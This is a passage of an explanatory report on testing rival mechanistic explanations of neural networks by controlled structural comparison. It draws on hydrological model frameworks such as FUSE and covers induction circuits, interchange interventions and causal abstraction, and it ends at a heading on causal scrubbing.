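# Testing competing mechanistic explanations of trained models by controlled structural comparison

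## What a mechanistic explanation of a trained network claims

Controlled structural comparison is a method for choosing between competing explanations of how a trained neural network produces some behaviour. A researcher compares two models, or two hypotheses about one model, that differ in a single stated element of structure, and keeps the data, fitting procedure and scoring the same for both. If the results differ, that element is probably the cause. Hydrologists developed the method for models of river catchments, which they build from interchangeable parts. This report covers its use in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do in terms of their internal computations.

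It is easier to produce a mechanistic explanation of a trained network than to choose between competing ones. Two groups can study the same network, run reasonable experiments and reach explanations that cannot both be right. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what kind of claim a mechanistic explanation makes, which in turn requires some background on the networks.

### Weights, activations and circuits

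A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs the calculation on examples, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations, which are the intermediate results of the calculation, still change with the input.

Researchers can read all of these numbers exactly, rerun any calculation, and overwrite any activation partway through. Yet they mostly do not know what procedure the network carries out, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science". Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers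 already know almost everything about a neural network's implementation, which is matrix multiplication on computer chips, but they still have to find the algorithm.

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ computes

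$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h* is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention module, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. The formula leaves out some rescaling. Because each module only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of the starting vector and everything the modules contributed, and so it makes sense to ask what any one of them contributed. The catch is that each contribution also depends on the earlier ones. Take one module out and the later terms of the sum change too.

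Attention moves information between positions. An attention module has several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes three short vectors called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the available positions, turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream. Training fixes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, but the proportions are activations and depend on the text.

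A component is any part of a model that a researcher can change separately, such as a head, a layer or a single direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that jointly produce a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in a small transformer with two layers and no MLP blocks. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the network predicts C. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward, so the position holding C also records that B came just before. At the final B, a head in the second layer forms a query that matches this record, so it attends mostly to C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

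### Presence, effect and operation

That story about the induction circuit bundles together claims of quite different strength. Take the first-layer head alone.

A cautious researcher might claim only that the activations at the position of C contain the identity of the preceding token. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not that anything later in the network uses it, because what an early layer adds to the residual stream can persist even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat an ordinary probe as a description of what can be decoded, and count it as mechanistic only once researchers have used the directions it identifies to intervene on the model.

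A stronger claim is that the head affects the behaviour. The standard test is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the head's output with something uninformative, such as zero or an average, and checks whether the network still continues with C. If it doesn't, the head matters on those inputs, but the test does not show what the head does there. Removing a radio's fuse stops the music, even though the fuse does not decode the broadcast. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction in the residual stream that experimenters found could steer a language model towards or away from refusing requests. This causal effect does not show that the direction is the only way the model represents refusal, or that it is the whole representation. Other equally important structures may have gone unnoticed.

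A further claim is that the head copies each token's identity one position forward, and that the second-layer head uses the copy to find its match. Only this claim is a mechanistic hypothesis in the full sense, because it specifies which internal parts of a trained network compute what, and how their results combine to produce a behaviour. It also implies a more specific prediction than either the probe result or the ablation result does. If the claim is right, overwriting the record at C's position so that it registers Q instead of B should make the second-layer head attend to C when the current token is Q, and no longer when it is B.

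Evidence that a circuit affects a behaviour, however much there is, does not establish how the circuit works. The two standard tests for whole circuits are necessity and sufficiency. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour persists when the experimenter leaves the circuit alone and replaces all other activations with ones from a corrupted input. Circuits that are small and pass both tests are rare, according to Barez and colleagues, partly because networks often have redundant pathways. Even a circuit that passes both is only a list of parts and connections, so two researchers could agree on the whole list and still disagree about the algorithm.

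Ayonrinde and Jaburi make much the same distinction. They hold that an explanation should reproduce the network's outputs and that its intermediate steps should also closely match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. Two programs can return the same sorted list after rearranging it in entirely different ways, so an explanation of one is not an explanation of the other. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at. This claim is more contentious, since other researchers have found networks for which several explanations pass the usual checks.

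### Where the rivals come from

On the induction account, the network completes A B C A B by finding the earlier B and repeating what followed it. Another account is that the network repeats whatever token stood three places before the one it has to predict. Both accounts give the same prediction for every text that repeats with a period of three. On either account, a probe for the preceding token could succeed, and ablating the head that draws on C's position would spoil the prediction. A researcher who had thought only of induction could therefore run all these tests, see induction pass each time, and report a good deal of support that doesn't help choose between the two accounts. The text A B C D A B does distinguish them, because induction predicts C and the three-back rule predicts D, but nobody would have a reason to try it without the second account in mind.

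The example is a toy, but it illustrates a common habit. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility, on selected examples, without comparing them against simple alternatives. Plausibility is a poor guide because standard methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out.

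Explanations can also compete when everyone accepts the evidence. Some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. In a well-known example, the same neuron of an image-recognition network became active for pictures of cats' faces and for pictures of cars seen from the front. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes instead that most of the apparent muddle in the early image model InceptionV1 came from faults in its architecture and from weak tools for studying it. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, which seems the right status for it. The cat-and-car neuron alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because both can account for it.

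In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin described how an investigator who has thought of an explanation develops a "parental affection" for it, and then without noticing seeks out the facts that suit it and neglects those that do not. His remedy was to set out every tenable explanation at the start and work on all of them, so that the investigator does not come to favour one. The biophysicist John Platt turned this into a procedure in *Strong Inference* (1964). He told scientists to devise alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that survived. Anyone who puts forward a theory should be able to say what experiment could disprove it. Platt was also wary of numerical agreement. A match to one or two decimal places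 may rule out very little, and even an exact match can fail to distinguish between rival theories. For example, the Bohr and Schrödinger theories of the atom predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, which governs the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

Platt's procedure follows a tree of hypotheses and eliminates a branch at every fork, whereas Chamberlin expected that several hypotheses would often survive together. His example was the basins of the Great Lakes, which he thought were formed partly by the blocking of old river valleys, partly by ice excavation and partly by sagging of the earth's crust, so the main problem was to measure the share of each. Several mechanisms may likewise contribute to the behavior of a network with redundant pathways. Someone who tests two mechanistic hypotheses against each other should therefore allow for both being correct, and ask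 how much each mechanism contributes.

This matters in practice mainly because researchers cannot simply work out a network's complete mechanism. Anthropic's interpretability team long had that as its main aim, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, had reported a similar turn at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Investigators who must act on a partial explanation need a way to tell whether it is wrong, because a wrong explanation will lead them to repair the wrong part.

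### What to compare with what

"Comparison" can mean three different experiments in this field, and many confusions come from mistaking the result of one for that of another.

A researcher can compare two rival explanations of one network by keeping its weights fixed and checking which explanation better predicts what the network does, on ordinary inputs or under intervention. The test on A B C D A B is an example. Its result applies to the network tested and may not hold for others.

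A researcher can also compare a network with itself by running it once intact and once with a head ablated. The weights are again the same, but the computation differs. This measures what the head contributes to a network whose other parts were trained alongside it. Researchers often use this measurement to choose between explanations, but a thirty-point drop in accuracy after an ablation favours one hypothesis over another only if the two predicted different drops.

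Finally, a researcher can train separate networks that differ in structure. The induction account requires a head in a later layer to use the output of a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer network could not run that circuit. If a one-layer network trained on the same data continued repeated texts just as well, that would show that the behaviour does not require the induction circuit. The two-layer network might still have one, because training can arrive at different solutions in different structures. For the same reason, deleting a head after training and training without it from the start can give opposite results without contradiction. The first network came to depend on the head during training, while the second learned a solution that doesn't use it.

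Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from a comparison of separately trained networks. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, Cammarata counts 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. If the count is right, it is evidence against the idea that a network of that size has to tangle its concepts. But the comparison changes several parts of the architecture at once, so it cannot show which changes made the neurons interpretable. Finding out would require adding the improvements one at a time, as hydrologists do with the process equations in their catchment models.

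## How hydrologists compare models by swapping one process at a time

A rainfall-runoff model predicts how much water a river will carry, given the rain that falls on its catchment, the area of land that drains into it. The models in this section treat a catchment as a handful of connected tanks, which hydrologists call stores. One store might stand for the water in the upper soil and another for the groundwater beneath it. Equations describe the flows into, out of and between the stores, and the model keeps the accounts. Leaving out a few minor terms, the account for the upper soil layer might read

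$$\frac{dS_1}{dt} = (p - q_{sx}) - e_1 - q_{12}$$

where *S*₁ is the water in the layer, *p* is precipitation, *q*ₛₓ is rain that runs off the surface without soaking in, *e*₁ is evaporation, and *q*₁₂ is percolation, the water that drains down into the next layer.

Hydrologists agree on the water balance, because water is conserved, but they disagree about how to calculate the flows on the right-hand side. Each flow has several reasonable equations, and these contain adjustable parameters, such as the capacity of a layer or its fastest drainage rate. Hydrologists usually set the parameters by calibration, which means searching for the values that bring the simulated river flow closest to the measured flow. Calibration is the equivalent of training a neural network, although a model of this kind has at most a couple of dozen parameters.

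Many people run these models only to get a good forecast. Dal Molin, Kavetski and Fenicia (2021) point out in *SuperflexPy 1.3.0* that hydrologists also use them to work out which processes matter inside a catchment. A good match to the river's flow is not enough for that purpose, because a model could reproduce the flow while misrepresenting the processes that produce it.

### Contests between whole models

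For years hydrologists compared models through intercomparison experiments. Several groups ran their own models on the same weather records, and the organisers compared the predictions with the measured river flow. In one experiment, the Model Parameter Estimation Experiment (MOPEX), eight models simulated rivers in the eastern United States.

Clark, Slater and colleagues (2008) write in *Framework for Understanding Structural Errors (FUSE)* that such contests showed how far models could diverge given the same input, but did much less to explain why. If one model beats another, the two probably differ in how they compute surface runoff, percolation and the seepage of groundwater into the river, and these parts interact. The groups in MOPEX also calibrated differently, some relying on parameter values chosen in advance and others trying to satisfy several measures of accuracy at once. Any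 of these differences could cause a difference in score. Cammarata's comparison of early and later versions of InceptionV1 has the same weakness.

### Seventy-nine models from shared parts

Clark and colleagues instead built FUSE, a kit for assembling models that differ only where the researcher wants them to. Every model runs in daily steps, treats the whole basin as a single unit, and divides the ground into a layer above the water table and a layer below it. They left out snow and vegetation because an earlier comparison had found large differences between models that included soil freezing and models that did not, and they did not want a model to perform better merely because it included a process the others lacked. They wanted to compare different but equally complete accounts of the same processes.

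Next they listed the decisions required to build such a model and collected several options for each from four established models: PRMS, Sacramento, TOPMODEL and ARNO/VIC. They regarded the options as equally plausible and had no prior view about which would do best.

Percolation shows what a swap looks like. Soil can hold a certain amount of water against gravity, and hydrologists call this amount field capacity. Water up to that level is tension water; anything above it is free water, which can drain. One option makes percolation depend on all the water in the upper layer, and another makes it depend on the free water alone:

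$$q_{12} = k_u\left(\frac{S_1}{S_{1,\max}}\right)^{c} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q_{12} = k_u\left(\frac{S_1^{F}}{S_{1,\max}^{F}}\right)^{c}$$

Here *k*ᵤ is the percolation rate when the layer is full, *c* is an exponent that controls how sharply drainage falls off as the layer dries, the superscript *F* marks free water, and "max" marks a capacity. Both equations have the same two adjustable parameters, but only one allows soil below field capacity to drain.

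Calibration can nearly hide that disagreement. Suppose half of the layer's capacity is tension water, and calibration sets the exponent to 5 in the total-water equation and 2 in the free-water equation, with the same *k*ᵤ. The two equations agree exactly when the layer is full. When it is three-quarters full, the total-water equation gives 24 per cent of the maximum rate and the free-water equation gives 25 per cent. When it is half full, the total-water equation gives 3 per cent and the free-water equation gives zero. To tell from the river's flow which equation was generating it, hydrologists would therefore need measurements from some fairly dry spells.

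FUSE varied four decisions in this way.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Upper layer | One store; separate tension and free water; two tension stores plus free water |
| Lower layer and base flow (groundwater seeping into the river) | Unlimited store with linear outflow; unlimited store with TOPMODEL's power law; fixed-size store with nonlinear outflow; tension store plus two parallel tanks |
| Percolation | Depends on total water; on free water; on free water and how dry the lower layer is |
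| Surface runoff | Saturated area depends on upper-layer tension water; on total upper-layer water; on lower-layer water |

Multiplying the options gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 models, but some combinations made no sense. For example, the total-water equation for percolation does not really suit an upper layer that the model has already split into separate stores. Clark and colleagues removed such combinations, which left 79 models.

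Everything else stayed fixed across the 79 models. They all received the same daily inputs (rain plus snowmelt, and potential evaporation), computed evaporation in the same way, and used the same form of delay for water travelling to the basin's outlet. The same numerical solver handled all the equations. The same automatic search calibrated every model to the same river record from 1980 to 1990, with 1979 as a warm-up year and a limit of 10,000 trial runs.

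With these controls, Clark and colleagues attributed any remaining difference in score solely to structure. This is very nearly right, except that the limit on trial runs could also affect scores, since a search is more likely to stop short of the best values when a model has more parameters to tune.

### A wet basin and a dry one

They tried the models on the wettest and the driest of the twelve MOPEX basins, the French Broad River in North Carolina and the Guadalupe River in Texas. The score was the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares a model's squared errors with those of a very crude forecast, the average flow repeated every day:

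$$NS = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(q_i^{\text{sim}} - q_i^{\text{obs}}\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(q_i^{\text{obs}} - \bar{q}^{\text{obs}}\right)^2}$$

In this formula, *q*ᵢ is the flow on day *i*, simulated or observed, and the bar marks the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts no better than the average flow scores 0. Because the errors are squared, floods count far more than ordinary days.

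In the French Broad, most of the 79 models scored close to 0.8, with only tiny differences between them. Clark and colleagues concluded that the parameters could compensate for differences in structure, much as the exponents do in the percolation example. Hydrologists use the term equifinality when different structures fit the same data about equally well. In *A Brief Analysis of Conceptual Model Structure Uncertainty Using 36 Models*, Knoben, Freer and colleagues calibrated 36 model structures on 559 catchments across the United States and also found equifinality in most of the catchments where snow does not dominate.

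The eight models from the MOPEX contest, however, had scored very differently from one another in the French Broad. Since 79 structures scored nearly the same there when calibrated the same way, a good part of the spread in the contest probably came from how the groups had calibrated their models, although the contest models also differed in structure.

In the Guadalupe, the scores of the 79 models ranged from about 0.4 to about 0.65, so structure did matter here. To find out which part of the structure mattered, Clark and colleagues ranked the days by the size of the error. About 70 per cent of the total error came from 10 of the 4,018 days in the record. All 10 were around heavy storms, which pointed to surface runoff.

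In every FUSE model, surface runoff (*q*ₛₓ) is the rain (*p*) that falls on saturated ground. If *A*c is the saturated fraction of the basin, then *q*ₛₓ = *A*c *p*, and the rival equations differ in how they compute *A*c. In the models that scored highest, the saturated area depended on how much water was in the lower layer, was small on average and changed slowly. This might help in a dry basin because the upper layer can fill within a day or two of rain, and a model that ties saturation to it will send much of the next storm's rain straight into the river. The lower layer takes longer to fill, so after a dry spell most of a storm's rain soaks in.

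### Why the winning equation stayed unconfirmed

Clark and colleagues had a controlled comparison, a clear difference in fit and a possible physical explanation for the difference, but they did not claim to have found out how the Guadalupe produces its floods.

The hydrologists had no measurements of the saturated area. The best models implied that it expands and contracts slowly, but the hydrologists could check this only against the river flow at the outlet, and the models' scores already came from fitting that same record. With maps of the wet ground in the basin, they could have tested the mechanism separately from the flow.

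The other reason was that none of the 79 models included infiltration-excess runoff, which occurs when rain falls faster than soil can absorb it, even if the soil is not saturated. The models left it out because a daily time step is too coarse to represent a short cloudburst. If this process matters in the Guadalupe, all of the saturated-area equations were compensating for its absence from the models, and the winner may only have been the one that compensated best. During large storms, most of the 79 models tended to be wrong in the same direction, as one would expect if they shared a flaw, but faulty rainfall data would produce the same pattern.

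The swap that mattered was also less clean than the percolation swap, because the winning option differs from its rivals both in which layer controls saturation and in the mathematical curve that turns stored water into saturated area. FUSE had no option that tied the lower layer to one of the other curves, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of the two changes produced the better fit. The ranking also depends heavily on a few storms, since ten days supply most of the error. Knoben (2024) notes that efficiency scores of this type can change a lot depending on which days are used to compute them.

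In *Hydrological field data from a modeller's perspective*, Clark, McMillan and colleagues (2010) compared competing process equations for the Mahurangi basin in New Zealand. They had measurements of soil moisture as well as rain and flow, so they could test the equations against the behaviour of the soil itself. They concluded that vertical drainage and base flow matter more in this basin than the rapid sideways flow of storm water below the surface.

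### What a fair swap requires

Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2011) turned this experience into a general programme, named after Chamberlin's essay, in *Pursuing the method of multiple working hypotheses for hydrological modeling*. They treat a catchment model as a set of linked hypotheses about which processes dominate and how they combine to produce the river's response. A single score for the whole model does not test any of these hypotheses individually.

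Their basic demand is that researchers be able to change small parts of a model separately. Some modular frameworks let users exchange one whole soil model for another. That swap changes decisions about drainage, runoff and storage all at once, so it has the same problem as the contests, on a smaller scale. Even a single equation can contain two decisions, as the saturated-area equations in FUSE do.

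The alternatives should also be of comparable complexity. Modellers often start with a simple model and add parts until it fits well enough. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia object that this explores only one branch of the possible models. If adding a groundwater store improves the fit, the model was probably missing something, but a different addition of the same size might have improved it as much. Modellers would need to compare the two additions to have grounds for favouring one.

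The equations must also be kept separate from the method used to solve them. For example, if a store holds 100 mm of water and drains at a rate of half its contents per day, the exact solution leaves 60.7 mm after one day. A crude solver that applies the starting rate for the whole day leaves 50 mm, and one that applies the final rate leaves 66.7 mm. These would look like different models of drainage, although the hypothesis is the same, and calibration would distort the drainage parameter to compensate for the solver's error. FUSE avoids most of this problem by solving each time step twice, once as a whole and once in two halves, and shortening the step if the answers disagree.

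Finally, the tests have to examine individual processes. Sometimes hydrologists can do this by analyzing the river record in more detail. They can look separately at periods when no rain is falling and the river is fed only by stored water. They can also plot how often the flow exceeds each level, and use the slope of that curve to check how a model handles vertical drainage. In other cases they need new measurements, such as groundwater levels. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia quote Keith Beven and Jim Freer's warning that a single flow record will not distinguish between many configurations of a catchment model "unless the detailed characteristics of these components can be specified independently". They agree with Beven about this, but dispute his way of deciding when to reject a model.

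A model can meet all these requirements and still have parts that depend on each other. TOPMODEL and VIC use similar relationships between stored water and runoff, but they can behave very differently because TOPMODEL applies the relationship to the saturated zone and VIC to the unsaturated zone. Clark and colleagues therefore recommend working in stages. The researcher first varies one component and keeps the rest of the model fixed, then repeats the swap in models with a different overall layout to check whether the same equation still performs better, and only then studies how several choices interact.

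Other frameworks give modelers more freedom than FUSE, which offers a choice of equations within a fixed template. *Elements of a flexible approach for conceptual hydrological modeling*, by Fenicia, Kavetski and Savenije, introduced SUPERFLEX, which builds models from generic stores, delays and connections. Dal Molin and colleagues describe Raven as a similar framework that also includes tools for calibration and uncertainty analysis.

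The companion paper to SUPERFLEX shows that the results of comparing models on one river may not apply to others. In *Elements of a flexible approach for conceptual hydrological modeling*, Kavetski and Fenicia (2011) applied seven SUPERFLEX structures and one widely used fixed model to four catchments, one in New Zealand and three in Luxembourg. They calibrated the models on two years of data and tested them on a third year. In two catchments, they also checked the models against groundwater levels not used in calibration. The best structure depended on the catchment, and the fixed model did not work well for every catchment.

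Even with a good kit, the data are usually not enough to identify the best equation. Prieto, Le Vine and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Bayesian Identification of Dominant Hydrological Mechanisms in Ungauged Catchments*, compared 624 FUSE structures on 16 Spanish catchments. They made the task hard by treating the rivers as if they had no flow records and estimating their flow statistics from other catchments. One equation was clearly more probable than its rivals in 27 per cent of the 112 combinations of process and catchment, and percolation was among the hardest processes to settle. In tests on artificial data from models with known equations, when the method identified an equation, it was correct between 60 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the errors in the data.

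### From catchments to networks

This method applies to neural networks by analogy. The trained network corresponds to the catchment, the system to be explained. The hydrologist's model corresponds to the explicit algorithm that a researcher thinks the network carries out, and a process equation corresponds to one step of that algorithm.

The two accounts of how a network completes A B C A B suit this method well. They differ only in the rule for picking which earlier token to copy, so a researcher can swap that rule and keep the rest of the account unchanged. Both versions fit texts that repeat every three tokens, so more such texts would not help choose between them, as with the French Broad.

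Ablation differs from a FUSE swap because the researcher does not refit the remaining weights afterwards. Training separate networks with different architectures is closer in procedure, since the researcher changes the structure and then refits all the parameters. But the results answer a different question, because FUSE's 79 models were all attempts to describe one river, and each separately trained network is more like another river than another model of the same one.

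A researcher can read or set any activation in a network and rerun the same input, without measurement error and as often as needed. Hydrologists cannot set the saturated area of the Guadalupe to a tenth of the basin in the middle of a storm, or send the same storm through twice. Researchers studying networks can therefore always check the components independently, as Beven and Freer asked. Clark and colleagues could not do so in Texas because the quantity they needed had not been measured. Equifinality is still a problem in networks, since two algorithms can both agree with every activation that a researcher has thought to check.

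Hydrologists have the advantage of knowing roughly which processes to look for. Water evaporates, percolates and runs off, the total has to balance, and four existing models supplied FUSE with options for each process. Researchers studying a trained network have no such list. Its layers and attention heads are easy to name, but they need not match the steps of the algorithm. The researcher has to propose both the steps and where in the network each one takes place. When a prediction fails, the proposed algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right and the researcher may have looked for one of its steps in the wrong place.

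## Writing rival explanations so that they predict different results

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One researcher thinks it adds *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*. Another thinks it starts with *b* and *c*. The network's answers cannot show who is right, because both procedures always give the same total. The researchers have to intervene inside the network. Before they do, each must write their explanation precisely enough to predict what an intervention would do if that explanation were true.

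### From a verbal account to a testable one

A testable explanation specifies the behaviour it explains and the inputs on which it should hold. Here the network outputs the sum of three whole numbers from 0 to 9. An explanation that is right for these inputs could be wrong for larger numbers, and the choice of inputs also limits which rival explanations a test can tell apart.

The researcher then writes the algorithm as a high-level causal model, which is a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one. The two accounts become

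$$S = a + b,\quad \text{output} = S + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = b + c,\quad \text{output} = a + S$$

The model is causal in the sense that a researcher can set a variable by hand and see the effect. Setting *S* to 20 in the model on the left makes the output 20 + *c*, whatever *a* and *b* were.

An alignment map states where in the network each variable is. The inputs and the output are easy to place, but *S* could be anywhere in between. Say both researchers propose the same location, L, which might be one layer's activations or a few directions within them. The hypotheses are now:

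- **H1:** L holds *a* + *b*.
- **H2:** L holds *b* + *c*.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out this procedure and illustrates it with the three-number sum. The researcher formulates a causal model, searches for an alignment, and tests each candidate alignment by experiment. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss real causal structure. The opposite problem arises when the map may take any form, because almost any algorithm can then be made to fit.

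H1 also needs splitting into claims that can fail separately:

1. L affects the answer.
2. What the network uses from L depends on *a* and *b*, but not on *c*.
3. L holds *a* and *b* already added together, not as two separate numbers.
4. A later part of the network adds *c* to the value in L.

A network could satisfy the first two claims but not the third. H1 would then be partly right, and the researcher would know which part to revise.

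H1 and H2 make a good pair because they specify the same behaviour, inputs, location and number of steps, and differ only in which two numbers the network adds first. If H2 had also placed its sum in a different layer, we could not tell whether a result favouring H1 was due to the layer or the sum. The saturated-area equations in FUSE had this problem.

### Finding inputs on which the rivals disagree

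The standard test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input and saves the activations at L, then runs it on a base input while replacing the activations at L with the saved ones. The researcher makes the same swap in the high-level model, by computing *S* from the source input and using it in place of the base input's *S*, and checks whether the two outputs match.

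Geiger and colleagues use (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. Under H1, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the network then adds the base's 3 to get 12. Under H2, the swap replaces 2 + 3 with 5 + 6, and the network then adds the base's 1, which also gives 12. An output of 12 therefore doesn't favor H1 over H2.

Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) separates them. H1 still predicts 12, but H2 now predicts 1 + 5 + 9 = 15.

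To find the general condition, write the source as (*a*′, *b*′, *c*′). H1 predicts *a*′ + *b*′ + *c*, and H2 predicts *a* + *b*′ + *c*′. The *b*′ cancels, so the predictions differ exactly when

$$a' - a \neq c' - c$$

The first and third numbers have to change by different amounts between the base and the source. Changing the middle number makes no difference. The original pair failed because its first and third numbers both rose by 3.

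A pair that separates H1 from H2 may not separate other possibilities. This table gives the output for the base (1, 2, 3) under eight hypotheses about L.

| What L holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 18 | 20 |
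| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the source (4, 5, 9), an output of 12 counts against H2 but would also occur if L held *c* alone. The source (4, 7, 9) gives a different output in every row.

If each number is drawn at random from ten equally likely values, H1 and H2 predict the same result for only 6.7 per cent of base-source pairs. But patterns in the data can make their predictions identical. If every input consisted of three consecutive numbers, such as (1, 2, 3) or (4, 5, 6), *a* and *c* would always change by the same amount, and ten thousand swaps would support both hypotheses equally. Ordinary text has many such patterns. For example, the subject of an English sentence is often also its first noun, so a head that finds subjects and a head that finds first nouns would behave much the same on most sentences.

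Vision scientists have faced the same difficulty, because networks that all classify ordinary images well are hard to tell apart on those images. In *Controversial Stimuli* (2020), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared several neural networks as models of how people recognise handwritten digits and small pictures of objects. They synthesised images on which the networks disagreed and asked people what they saw. Networks that had learned what the images in each class tend to look like predicted people's judgements better than networks trained only to assign labels, although none predicted them fully.

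The same approach works when the candidate explanations are high-level causal models of a network. It is also easier, because a short program can compute each model's predictions for thousands of base-source pairs and keep the pairs on which they disagree before anyone runs the network.

### Scoring the swaps

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

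$$\mathrm{IIA}(H,N) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L\leftarrow x'}(x) = H_{S\leftarrow x'}(x)\,\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of base-source pairs, *x* is the base and *x*′ is the source. *N* with the subscript L ← *x*′ is the network with L set to its value on the source, and *H* with the subscript *S* ← *x*′ is the high-level model after the matching change. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

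If L held *a* + *b*, then on random pairs H1 would score 100 per cent and H2 would score 6.7 per cent. On pairs chosen so that H1 and H2 predict different results, H2 would score zero. On consecutive numbers, both would score 100 per cent. The score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how they chose the pairs.

Geiger and colleagues later developed the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They note that interchange-intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input, so any evidence about the mechanism has to come from pairs that differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which the two measures differ. A small network with two true-or-false inputs gives the correct answer on all four possible inputs, but its interchange-intervention accuracy is 81.25 per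 cent. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and 6 of the resulting 32 swaps give the wrong output.

Ideally, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that each intervention on one of the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. To establish this for the three-number sum, Geiger and colleagues require a match on every possible pair of base and source inputs, both for the location of *a* + *b* and for the location that carries *c*. Testing every combination soon requires a lot of computation. *Causal Abstraction* describes a task in which each input is four shapes of three possible kinds, so there are 81 inputs. The algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. Swapping one variable involves 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both from separate sources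 involves 531,441. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of the combinations.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the three-number problem on a real language model, the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They trained it until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They then tested seven hypotheses at each layer, each stating that part of the residual stream held one of the numbers, the sum of a particular pair, or the total. For each hypothesis, they used an automatic search for the part of the residual stream that matched it best.

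Pîslar and colleagues could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, *a* + *b* scored higher than *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use *a*, but not *c*, when it processes *b*. This favours H1 over H2, but only by degree, since none of the pairwise sums scored perfectly in those layers. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a score of 70 per cent would mean that the explanation is mostly right or thoroughly misleading.

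The tests for single numbers matter because swapping the whole of L cannot test the third claim in H1. Every swap would give *a*′ + *b*′ + *c* even if L held *a* and *b* separately and a later component added them. If a researcher can alter part of L in a way that changes *a* but not *b*, the network has not yet merged the two.

The hypothesis about the total scored 100 per cent at every layer, including layers where the network had done no adding. Any part of the network that carries everything the answer depends on will pass this test, because swapping it produces the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model. It would rank first among the seven hypotheses by score alone, even though it contains no claim about intermediate steps. Rivals should therefore be equally detailed. H1 and H2 each specify one partial sum, so their scores are comparable with each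 other but not with the trivial model's.

Pîslar and colleagues also let different hypotheses cover different inputs, and they measure the strength of a combined explanation by the share of inputs it explains non-trivially. In a second task, on true-or-false logic, single hypotheses were perfectly faithful on at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75 per cent. This fits Chamberlin's expectation that several causes would operate together. But the method assigns inputs to hypotheses based on which swaps succeeded, and this favours combinations. A fairer test would score the combination on swaps not used in the assignment.

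### Causal scrubbing

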